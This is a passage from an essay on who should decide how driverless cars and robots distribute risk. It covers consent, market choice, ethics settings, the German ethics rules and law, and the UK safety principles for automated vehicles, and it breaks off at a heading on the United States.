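Requiring everyone's consent would be absurd, because if any pedestrian could veto any risk, there could be no traffic, including ambulances. People who share streets impose small risks on one another all day without asking. The safety figures are a good reason to allow robotaxis on the road without everyone's consent, but the company must still justify to bystanders each choice that puts them at greater risk than necessary.

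### Which bystander should bear the risk?

Bystanders don't all want the same thing. In one of Thoma's examples, a driverless car approaches someone stumbling at the side of a two-lane carriageway, while a car carrying two people comes up behind in the outer lane. If the driverless car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that the stumbling person falls in front of it and dies. If it moves out, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The driverless car's own passenger is safe either way.

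The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying in the lane and 0.002 for moving out. Thoma thinks that many human drivers, even with time to reflect, would still stay to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer is deciding for the whole fleet. Over 100,000 such moments, staying would kill about 300 people, while moving out would kill about 200, with only about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250. It therefore seems unreasonable for the designer to choose staying.

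So it matters whose proxy the car is. If it acts for individual drivers, it should perhaps share their caution, even though about 100 more people would die. If it acts for designers or regulators, it will make choices that many drivers would reject on reflection, and companies or governments will control decisions that people used to make for themselves. Thoma thinks either answer involves a real sacrifice.

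The user's consent doesn't help here, because the user isn't at risk and so has no claim to give up. The car can't ask the people who are at risk, and they would disagree if it could. The stumbling person would want the car to move out, and the two people in the other car would want it to stay.

Philosophers sometimes deal with this kind of conflict by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three would face these risks:

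staying: ⅓ × 0.3% = 0.1%

moving out: ⅔ × 0.1% ≈ 0.07%.

That person would want the car to move out, which matches the designer's answer. This is hypothetical consent, and here it gives a clear and fairly attractive result.

A thought experiment about hypothetical consent shows only that a rule would be reasonable from a certain point of view. Nobody has agreed to anything, so hypothetical consent is not a weaker kind of actual consent. People also know a good deal about which position they are likely to occupy. Someone too poor to own a car or take a robotaxi will meet the fleet mostly on foot, and can fairly ask why that should be left out of the calculation.

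Thoma mentions another weakness of minimising expected deaths. If a car must harm one of two people, then under this rule always harming the same one is as good as tossing a coin. Most people, and certainly the person who would otherwise always be harmed, would think the coin fairer.

### What one person can settle

Millar imagined an animal lover who would rather hit the tunnel wall than a deer. If she is alone in the car and the road is otherwise empty, her consent nearly settles the matter. She understands the risk, it falls on her, and another driver can choose differently without affecting her.

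If a child rather than a deer is in the car's path, she can still give up her own protection, so a car could offer to swerve into the wall on her behalf, provided she asks for it and the swerve endangers nobody else. She can't give up the child's protection, so a setting that makes the car drive on needs some other justification. If her family is in the back seat, she can't choose the wall as freely, because her consent doesn't cover them and the younger ones can't consent for themselves.

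Consent to the use of data is limited in much the same way. A driver can decide whether a company may keep video of him at the wheel, and a Moral Machine player can decide whether to take part in a study, but neither can decide how much room a fleet of cars will leave a cyclist.

Asking people one at a time can't settle questions like that. One cyclist might be content with a metre of room while the next wants two, but the car can't tell them apart, so it needs one rule for both. The same is true of the speed outside a school, which lane should carry the risk, and how much safer than a human driver a robotaxi has to be. Leonora Camner, a parent and street-safety campaigner in Santa Monica, told the Los Angeles Times columnist that more Waymos, along with better street design, would make the streets safer for children. The Austin school district wanted Waymos off the road when children were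 about. Both positions are reasonable, but whichever one is adopted applies to every child on the street.

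## Leaving the choice to makers and buyers

Somebody has to decide how fast robotaxis drive past a school, even if parents and school districts never agree on it. In 2017 the ethicist Dominic Martin considered four candidates for making such decisions: the machine's maker, its users, the public, and other machines built for the purpose. Martin thought each had shortcomings.

Makers understand the machine best, but they also profit from selling it. Martin recalls that American car lobbyists objected whenever officials tried to tighten safety standards. Users know what they want from the machine, but the harm may fall on someone else. People also choose differently under pressure than when they have time to think. A man late for a flight may pick a setting he would have rejected the evening before.

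A public consultation can include everyone exposed to the machine, but someone still has to decide whom to ask and what to do when the answers show no clear trend. Handing the decision to another machine mostly postpones it, because someone has to build that machine too. If its maker shapes how it learns, the maker is again making the decision.

Martin concluded that different approaches suit different machines and decisions, which seems right. The public doesn't need to vote on how loudly a robot vacuum cleaner should beep. In practice, makers and buyers settle most such questions, and there are good reasons to let them.

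### The case for a market

Most residents of one care home might want the robot to tell a nurse whenever they refuse a pill, while most residents of another might want it to leave them alone. If several firms sell care robots, each home can buy the one that suits it, whereas a single rule would force one home to live with the other's choice. A minority with unusual values loses most of its disputes when designers average people's answers, but in a market it can buy a different robot.

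Markets also correct some mistakes quickly. A firm whose robots annoy people can change the software in days, while a legislature may need a year. Tesla removed its rolling-stop function with a single update, though only after a regulator intervened. A government that regulates early also has to guess which harms will occur.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives firms a reason to care about people who buy nothing from them. In August 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside a parked car. Tesla contested the verdict, but other carmakers have reason to worry about awards that large. Insurers add to the pressure by charging more for machines that hurt people. A company such as Waymo, which runs its own cars, has no driver to blame,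 so it has a financial reason to avoid hitting pedestrians even if no passenger asks about them.

Leaving the choice to buyers works only if they know what they are buying. In a letter published in June by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla had promoted Full Self-Driving with misleading safety figures. Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. It compared its cars with all cars on American roads, which are older on average and lack newer safety features. It also attributed crashes to the software only if the software was on or had been switched off within the previous five seconds, while the regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The senators called this gap between what sellers and buyers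 know "a classic market failure".

Honest statistics would help buyers, but pedestrians aren't party to the sale. The risk to them is an externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Whether a market in driverless cars protects pedestrians depends on how much buyers care about them and on who pays when a car hits someone on foot.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

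Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about cars that can save pedestrians only by killing their own passenger. They ran six online surveys on Mechanical Turk between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants, each paid 25 cents. *Science* published the work in 2016.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
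| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | Median points, out of 100, for a car that kills its passenger to save ten: 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people, 33 as a car to buy |
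| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100: 21 if the government required the sacrifice, 59 if it didn't |

In the third study, participants imagined a family member in the car with them. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but they didn't want to own a car that would make it.

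Plenty of taxpayers would never send the government a voluntary donation but support a law that makes everybody pay. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants, by contrast, didn't want the law either. Their support was highest when an algorithm could save ten people, and even then it averaged only about 40 out of 100.

Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that regulation could backfire. If a rule that saves a few pedestrians puts people off driverless cars, more people may die in ordinary ones. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, that driverless cars prevent 90 per cent of them, and that the ratings in the last study equal the share of drivers who switch:

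- Without the rule, 59 per cent switch. The remaining human drivers account for 410 deaths and the driverless cars for 59, a total of 469.
- With the rule, 21 per cent switch. The human drivers account for 790 deaths, so the total is far higher even if the rule prevents every death involving a driverless car.

The last assumption is the weak one. A rating of 59 on a slider doesn't mean that 59 per cent of people would buy the car, and the participants had just read a description of it killing them. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves said that the gap might not last, since the public had only begun to think about the issue. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, and their passengers don't choose whom the car would sacrifice.

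*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a later survey in Britain and Japan, which also found that rules could put buyers off, but for a different reason. Most Japanese respondents preferred cars that put pedestrians first, while the British were divided. Whichever setting was compulsory, fewer people said they would buy a driverless car than when its behaviour was left unspecified. The paper suggests that letting owners choose might save the most lives, at least at first, because more people would buy the cars.

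That comparison is a little unfair to compulsory settings, because some of the people who said yes to an unspecified car had presumably imagined one that suited them. But the Japanese answers are still a reason not to assume that all buyers are selfish.

### The ethical knob

Martin mentions a joke that a driverless car should have a control for moral theories, like the balance dial on a car radio. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed something close to it in earnest. Their knob is an ethics setting, a control that fixes how a machine weighs its user's interests against other people's. It has three positions:

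- Altruistic: the car sacrifices its passengers to save others.
- Impartial: everyone counts equally, so the car minimises deaths.
- Egoistic: the car sacrifices others to save its passengers.

If the passengers are safe either way, the knob makes no difference and the car minimises deaths. An owner could turn the knob before each trip, for instance when a child is on board.

Real crashes involve chances and not certainties, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. It gives the passenger's life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and an outsider's life the weight 1 − *x*. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and going straight on would kill an outsider with probability *q*, the car swerves when

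x × p < (1 − x) × q.

In their example, *x* is 0.6, so the passenger counts one and a half times as much as the outsider. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight on has a 90 per cent chance of killing the outsider. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight on, so the car swerves. If the outsider's risk were 70 per cent, the weighted risk of going straight on would fall to 0.28, and the car would go straight on even though that is more likely to kill someone.

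At a setting of 0.6, the knob changes the car's choice only when the risks to the passenger and the pedestrian are fairly close. At 0.9, the passenger counts nine times as much as the pedestrian, so the car would expose a pedestrian to almost a 9 per cent chance of death to spare its passenger a 1 per cent chance.

The argument for letting the owner turn the knob is partly about autonomy. The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?* warns that designers who claim moral authority may lose users' trust. Contissa and colleagues add a legal reason. Many legal systems have a defence called the state of necessity, which excuses a driver who kills someone as the only way to stay alive. The defence much less clearly covers a maker who decides in advance whom the car will kill, because the maker is in no danger. They think the passenger may be able to use it, because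 the passenger's own life is at stake.

In their view, no legal system would accept a maker programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, yet, oddly, an owner could choose that behaviour and perhaps escape punishment. The defence normally requires a present danger and a proportionate response. Someone who sets a dial before driving is not yet in danger, and killing several people to save one hardly looks proportionate. A court could reasonably treat the owner more like the programmer than like a driver who has to react in an instant.

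### One setting for everybody

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reject personal settings and want a mandatory one that minimises the risk of harm to people in traffic. They argue that this is in everyone's interest, including owners who would rather have a car that puts them first, because free choice would produce a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off when all do.

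Suppose that you and your neighbour each own a driverless car, and each of you is sometimes in the way of the other's. If both cars are impartial, each of you has a 4 in a million chance of dying in a crash this year. Switching your car to protect you first lowers your own risk by 1 in a million and raises your neighbour's by 3. The table gives your risk first and your neighbour's second, in chances per million:

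| | Neighbour's car is impartial | Neighbour's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Your car is impartial | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Your car is selfish | 3, 7 | 6, 6 |

The selfish setting cuts your risk from 4 to 3 if your neighbour's car is impartial, and from 7 to 6 if your neighbour's car is selfish. The same is true for your neighbour, so you both choose the selfish setting and each end up with a risk of 6. A rule that made both cars impartial would have kept each risk at 4.

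The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from what "impartial" means. An impartial car already takes the action with the fewest expected deaths, so a selfish setting that changes the car's action normally adds more risk for other people than it removes for the owner. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* uses the same kind of game as the basis for experiments on how people weigh injuries to drivers and pedestrians.

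The claim that a mandatory setting is in *everyone's* interest is harder to defend, because it assumes that people are about equally exposed to each other's cars. If you hardly ever walk or cycle, your neighbour's selfish setting might add only 0.3 to your risk instead of 3. When both cars are selfish, your risk is then 4 − 1 + 0.3 = 3.3, which is lower than the 4 you would have under the rule, so you have no selfish reason to vote for the rule. A pensioner who goes everywhere on foot gains nothing from selfish cars and has a strong reason to want the rule. The people who need protection most are therefore not in a dilemma with car owners, and their case for a mandatory setting depends more on fairness than on mutual advantage.

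Gogoll and Müller accept that the surveys give their argument only weak support, since people may think a sacrifice is right without wanting it to be law. Their argument is about what people would choose if they thought through the consequences, and ratings from survey participants paid 25 cents can't settle that.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. This is attractive because it avoids programming cars to kill anybody in particular. But even without such settings, a car's programming determines how fast it goes and how much room it leaves a cyclist, and those choices distribute risk whether or not anyone calls them ethics.

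### Putting a price on the harm

The payoff table also leaves out money. Suppose a court would award $10 million for a death and you value your own safety at the same rate. The selfish setting is worth $10 a year to you, because it removes a 1 in a million chance of losing $10 million. It also adds $30 a year to the compensation you can expect to owe, because it adds a 3 in a million chance of killing your neighbour. An insurer who knew your setting would raise your premium by about $30, so you would be paying $30 for $10 worth of safety and would do better to switch back.

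In general, if the selfish setting reduces the owner's risk by *b* and raises other people's by *c*, it stops being worthwhile once the owner has to pay more than the fraction

b / c

of the harm. Here that is a third. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for the egoistic setting, so Gogoll and Müller's dilemma arises only if the extra charge is too small.

Under current arrangements it probably would be. Many American states require drivers to carry only tens of thousands of dollars of insurance for each person they injure. If the insurer would never pay more than $50,000, the selfish setting adds about 15 cents a year to its expected costs instead of $30. The victim's family could sue the owner for the rest, but most owners don't have $10 million. The insurer would also need to know the setting, and a cyclist's family would have to show that the setting made a difference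 in that crash.

Wealth causes problems even when the price is set correctly. Someone who would pay $50 a year to remove a 1 in a million risk will pay the $30 premium, so rich owners could keep buying protection that puts pedestrians at greater risk. Courts also often base compensation partly on lost earnings, so killing a pensioner can cost less than killing an executive, and the person who died doesn't receive the money in either case.

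Liability is likely to work better on companies than on individual owners. A robotaxi firm can afford large awards, has enough crashes to learn what its choices cost, and can't say that a customer chose the car's settings. This is a good argument for making fleet operators pay in full. The argument is weaker for privately owned cars whose makers can say that the driver was responsible.

### Mad Max

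Most disputes over settings will be about ordinary driving. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* recommends studying how aggressively a car should overtake, or how fast it should go when a passenger has a connection to catch. Tesla already lets customers choose among several driving profiles in Full Self-Driving, including a slow one called Sloth. In October 2025, reports appeared of a much faster one called Mad Max.

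Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, describes a social media post that Tesla shared. The post praised the "Mad Max" profile for weaving through traffic at speed and recommended it to people running late. Other users reported that cars using the profile could exceed the speed limit.

Suppose the profile makes the car drive 20 miles of motorway at 75 miles an hour instead of 65. The owner arrives about two and a half minutes earlier, but the car would have a third more kinetic energy in any collision at that speed. Unlike an owner who sets an ethical knob to egoistic, this owner shares the danger, which gives even selfish drivers some reason to be careful. But people in the next lane also face more risk, and they don't arrive any sooner.

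Letting owners choose how aggressively their cars drive is only partly new, because people have always been free to drive badly and pay the fines. But a bad driver has to keep making bad decisions, while a Tesla owner picks a profile once from a menu and the software then weaves through traffic. The maker also designs the profile, promotes it and can send it to a whole fleet overnight. If it is too aggressive, many cars will be too aggressive in the same way.

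The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. This legal position is unsurprising, since Full Self-Driving requires constant supervision, but it allocates risk poorly because it makes the driver legally responsible for a style of driving that Tesla designed and sells. The Miami verdict suggests that juries won't always hold the driver solely responsible.

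No recall or finding about Mad Max itself appears to have followed. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), NHTSA's wider investigation of traffic violations by Full Self-Driving began with reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and by April 2026 the agency had held a series of meetings with Tesla about it.

In March 2026 the agency also upgraded an investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means officials have found enough to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. The investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2024, concerns how the software handles poor visibility, such as fog and sun glare, not how aggressively it drives. Nearly all of the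 55 documents in the public file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, so buyers could have learned very little from them.

The petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools raises the problem without a driver to blame. NHTSA puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If the allegation is true, the agency can't hold the customer responsible for the speed, because the customer is a passenger.

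### Constitutions for robots

A menu offers buyers only the choices that the maker includes. The maker decides everything else, usually in ways that outsiders can't inspect. Google DeepMind has tried writing some of those decisions in plain English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a "constitution" as a list of rules that goes into the prompt of the model controlling a robot. The model checks each instruction against the rules and can refuse it.

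People could write such a list by hand, as Isaac Asimov did in 1942 with his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, but they would struggle to foresee everything that can go wrong in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues had models write the rules:

1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people with cameras on their heads.
2. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
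3. Gemini invented situations and instructions to go with the new picture, some desirable and some not, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One of them was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."
4. A program combined the rules. The most successful method added a rule only if the list didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

In a further process, a language model looks for a case in which following a rule would be a mistake, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot surgeon might refuse to make a life-saving cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. After ten rounds, the rules tended to become general and wordy.

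The researchers tested the constitutions by comparing the model's verdicts on instructions with people's verdicts. The instructions came from the altered pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, including some based on science fiction. The best result was 84.3 per cent agreement, higher than with no constitution or with rules written by people. Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

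These are respectable scores for a model that Google replaced long ago, but even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people on one instruction in six. Adding a constitution also changed the question from whether an instruction was undesirable to whether it violated the rules. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people answer differently when asked about a rule instead of a description. A model might too, so some of the improvement may come from the wording.

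People had little part in producing the rules. They labelled 1,140 instructions in the evaluation questions, but none of the 288,421 in the picture set used to generate the constitutions. The rules reflect what Gemini predicted could go wrong, and those predictions depended on how Google had trained it. In this case, leaving the decision to Martin's fourth candidate, a machine that decides for other machines, means indirectly leaving it to the maker.

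Written rules do have a large advantage over a network trained on driving videos, because a reader can spot a bad rule and fix it in a couple of minutes. For example, one generated constitution includes the rule that the robot should "obtain consent before performing any actions". That is considerate in a bedroom, but a delivery robot that followed it literally would have to ask everyone on a crowded pavement before it moved.

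Sermanet and colleagues write that humans should have the final say. In their process, a group of people reviews each generated constitution and can edit it, and new users can then add or remove rules. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, while a hospital needs robots that work close to people. Because laws and cultures differ, the researchers don't recommend one constitution for everybody. They say theirs are for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees. No regulator or public body has therefore had to approve them.

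If a firm sold robots this way, its staff would draft the rules and the hospital that bought the robots would revise them. A visitor who met a robot in the corridor could read the rules if the hospital published them, but would have no say in them.

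## Settling the choice by democratic procedures

A decision has democratic legitimacy when it can rightly bind people because they had a fair say in the procedure that produced it. A visitor who meets a robot in a hospital corridor may have no say in the hospital's rules but usually has some say in the country's laws. If parliament has decided how close a robot may come to people, the visitor can look up who voted for the rule, read their reasons and help vote them out.

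Legitimacy is different from being right. A robotaxi firm might pick the correct speed for passing a school and still have no authority to choose it on the town's behalf. The town council does have that authority, so its limit would bind drivers who voted against it even if the limit were a little too high.

### Four procedures

A government can run a poll, have a selected group of citizens deliberate, appoint a commission of experts, or pass a law and leave a regulator to apply it.

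A poll improves on driving videos because people know which question they are answering, but it seldom records their reasons. Deliberation is slower but collects the reasons too. A participant who arrives thinking that cars should always protect their passengers may have to defend that view to a cyclist. In 2018, over 150 people in five British towns and cities each attended three workshops on driverless vehicles for the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *CAV public acceptability dialogue*.

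| Procedure | Reasons | Accountability | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Usually none | The pollster answers for the method but nobody answers for the result | Run another poll |
| Citizens' deliberation | Participants give reasons and hear other people's | Participants answer to nobody outside the room | Convene another group |
| Expert commission | A published report | The minister who appointed the experts answers for the choice | Appoint new experts or reject their advice |
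| Law and regulator | Debates, explanatory notes and written decisions | Voters can remove legislators, and courts can overrule regulators | Amend the law or withdraw a permit |

A dataset does badly on every criterion. Commuters filmed pushing past each other don't give reasons for what they do and aren't accountable to voters, and only the firm that holds the footage can change what the robot learns from it.

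A law is the only one of the four procedures that can normally force a carmaker to do anything. Legislators can use the others to learn what people want or what experts think, and a sensible government uses more than one of them.

### The German rules

Germany started with a 14-member expert commission, appointed by the transport minister, which published its report as *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). A former constitutional judge chaired it, and the members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the automobile club and the consumer federation. No member came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

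The commission agreed on 20 rules. These matter most for deciding who bears the risk:

- A government may license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers.
- Cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.
- When harm is unavoidable, a car must protect people before animals or property.
- When an accident is unavoidable, a car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
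- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The rule against offsetting seems to conflict with permission to reduce injuries. The commission explains this by when the decision is made, comparing the programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine lowers everyone's risk but may harm a few people, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. Programming a car to injure as few people as possible could likewise be acceptable if it reduces every road user's risk equally. Choosing to kill an identified person to save several others is different because that person gains nothing from it.

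Suppose each person's yearly risk of dying on the road is 5 in 100,000 with human drivers, and driverless cars that ignore age would cut it to 3. Programming the cars to favour the young might lower a child's risk to 2 but raise a pensioner's to 4. The pensioner would still be safer than with human drivers, but less safe than with cars that ignore age, so the preference fails the commission's test.

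The explanation doesn't settle every case. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can only affect how many of them die. The commission also described a car on a hillside road that must either go over a cliff with its driver or hit some children. In its view, nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, but people in a car must not sacrifice uninvolved people, and no action by the car would satisfy both principles here.

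### Which should yield?

Millions of Moral Machine players preferred to save the young, so a democrat might ask why 14 appointed people should overrule them.

One reason is that the majority view is unstable. Most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys chose to treat young and old equally when given that option. But respondents still favoured the young in Awad and colleagues' slider data, so instability alone isn't enough to settle the matter.

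A better reason is that in a constitutional democracy some claims don't depend on winning a vote. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) defend surveys against critics who call them worthless, but they accept that even a popular law must not violate constitutional rights. They imagine a population in which 70 per cent are elderly and a majority votes to save the elderly first. Few people would think the vote settled the question, and a vote to save the young first seems no better.

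A rule that favours children gives each person extra protection early in life and takes some away later, so it is fairer than a rule that favours men or executives. This is a serious argument for the majority's view. But today's pensioners grew up without driverless cars, so they would lose protection now without having had the extra protection as children.

Paulo and Kirchmair, two of the same researchers, later proposed a tie-breaker in a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. They argue that a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and serious moral theories. On age, the surveys conflict and so do the theories. A utilitarian may count the years of life a child has left, while a Kantian rejects any such distinction. Their tie-breaker is human rights, which favour equal treatment. Hölzer replies that this may only restate the moral view that people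 should not suffer discrimination, and that it can rule out bad policies without identifying the best of those left.

The survey majority's preference on age should yield, at least until its supporters have persuaded a legislature and the courts. That would be especially hard in Germany, where the constitution protects human dignity and bars any amendment affecting that principle.

The case for following the majority is stronger on whether to save the greater number. The commission's members disagreed about this, so there was no expert verdict for the public to overrule. Paulo and colleagues quote Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, who found it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed".

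### What German law adopted

Parliament turned part of this advice into law in 2021. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

1. It avoids and reduces harm.
2. If harm is unavoidable, it considers the importance of what is at stake and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it must endanger one human life or another, it gives no extra weight to anyone because of personal features.

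The notes in the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), cite the commission, human dignity and the right to life as reasons for these requirements. They say a general rule is more suitable because no law could list every possible dilemma. The requirements don't mention offsetting victims, and they leave the choice between one victim and two as open as the commission did.

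The law also covers the more common case of a car that can't get past an obstacle without breaking a rule. The car must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre, and send its data to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. Engineers don't have to teach the car which rules people ignore, because a person takes responsibility each time. Asking for approval would be tiresome at every stop sign, but it suits occasional problems such as fallen bins and broken traffic lights.

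A state authority must also approve the area where the cars operate. The bill provided for a review after 2023. A separate ordinance, available on the legal website Verkehrslexikon, sets out the detailed requirements. Manufacturers must submit a catalogue of test scenarios, and the federal vehicle authority checks the car against the requirements.

The ban on personal features applies only when the car can no longer avoid endangering somebody. A car can still slow down outside a school because children are nearby, which is a good use of a distinction by age. The ban also can't mean that engineers should ignore age when they collect data. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small people. Engineers need data that labels people as children or adults to check whether a car misses more children.

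Hölzer also doubts that cars should choose between victims at all. Current systems can't reliably detect age or sex, they can't always count the people in front of them, and swerving adds dangers that the car can't predict. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default. This seems sensible for today's cars, though it doesn't help decide how fast to drive or how much room to leave a cyclist.

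### The careful and competent driver

Britain tried to settle more of those ordinary driving choices by law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which guides the decision to allow a vehicle on the road and the yearly assessment of how the fleet performs. Under the Act, the statement should aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer with them than without them.

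The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving. The official commissions that reviewed the law had considered two other standards, a driver who never causes an accident and the average driver. The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard. The department regards this as higher than the average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

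Members of the public had a part in this. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) presents research that Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues carried out for the department in six workshops across three places, where people had time to learn about the standard and discuss trade-offs. Participants gave the standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it was higher than the average. They often found its wording ambiguous, and they described good driving by what drivers do rather than by crash statistics. The draft also describes good driving this way, although most respondents to an open call for evidence had done so too.

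One workshop participant wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against one, mostly because small fleets can't supply enough data. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles driven, so a new fleet that was exactly that dangerous would still have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 600 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were safer, and it can't drive that far before it has permission to start.

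Instead, the draft has ten principles. Some would apply to any driver, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Three others bear directly on who gets a say and who bears the risk:

- Principle 6 says that vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
- Principle 7 requires consideration for people most at risk in a collision, including children, older adults and disabled people.
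- Principle 10 says that when an assessment uses data from human drivers, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules.

Under Principle 10, a company whose recorded drivers nearly all roll through stop signs couldn't defend its car by showing that the car drives like them. The principle covers evidence of safety and doesn't directly restrict training data, but a car that learned the habit would also fail the requirement to obey traffic law.

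Principle 6 bans disproportionate increases in risk, but this would not rule out a fleet that made passengers much safer and cyclists barely safer, because no group's risk would increase. Under the same principle, makers should also seek to minimise risk to everyone, and a regulator could use that to demand better protection for cyclists. This would be easier if the statement called for such protection directly.

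The consultation opened on 17 June 2026 to anyone, with or without technical knowledge. It closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of government correspondence.

### From a phrase to a test

To test whether a car meets a standard expressed as an adjective, engineers need a reference driver, a simulated person whose behaviour in a given situation they can calculate and compare with the car's.

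The UN lane-keeping regulation includes a simple one. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 times the force of gravity over 0.6 seconds. The regulation uses this driver for situations such as another car cutting in on a motorway, but the same arithmetic works in a town. At 30 miles an hour, the driver covers:

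- 15.4 metres before braking starts;
- 7.6 metres while the braking builds up;
- 8.2 metres under full braking.

That makes a stopping distance of about 31 metres. If a child steps out 35 metres ahead, the reference driver stops in time, so an automated car that hits the child fails the test. If the child steps out 25 metres ahead, the reference driver hits the child at about 22 miles an hour, so an automated car passes the test if it avoids the child or hits the child at a lower speed.

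But this driver is only competent. A careful driver might have seen the school and slowed to 20 miles an hour. The same reactions would then stop the car in 18 metres. A test that starts the reference driver at the automated car's own speed, as Waymo's model of the Santa Monica crash did, leaves out this earlier slowing.

Waymo has long compared its software with a simulated driver who always watches the road. In an earlier study of 16 reconstructed fatal crashes, this driver avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12. That advantage is much smaller than the one Waymo reports over average drivers, so the choice of reference driver greatly affects how safe a car looks. The Department for Transport notes that an "ideal human driver" of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

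In 2026, researchers from Waymo and TU Delft, a Dutch university, presented a reference driver that is closer to a real person. It gathers evidence that something is wrong and acts once the evidence is strong enough, rather than after a fixed reaction time. It therefore responds sooner to an obvious danger than to an ambiguous one, as people do. It chooses between braking and steering by predicting where each would lead.

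A regulator could turn such a model into a test by running it through the same situation many times. If it crashes in 30 runs out of 100, the regulator could require the automated car to crash in no more than 30 per cent of its own runs, or could set a stricter limit based on only the best tenth of the simulated drivers. Neither the model nor the phrase "careful and competent" determines which limit to use. Waymo has good data and good reasons to build such models, but it shouldn't set the pass mark for its own cars.

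### Who decides in the United States

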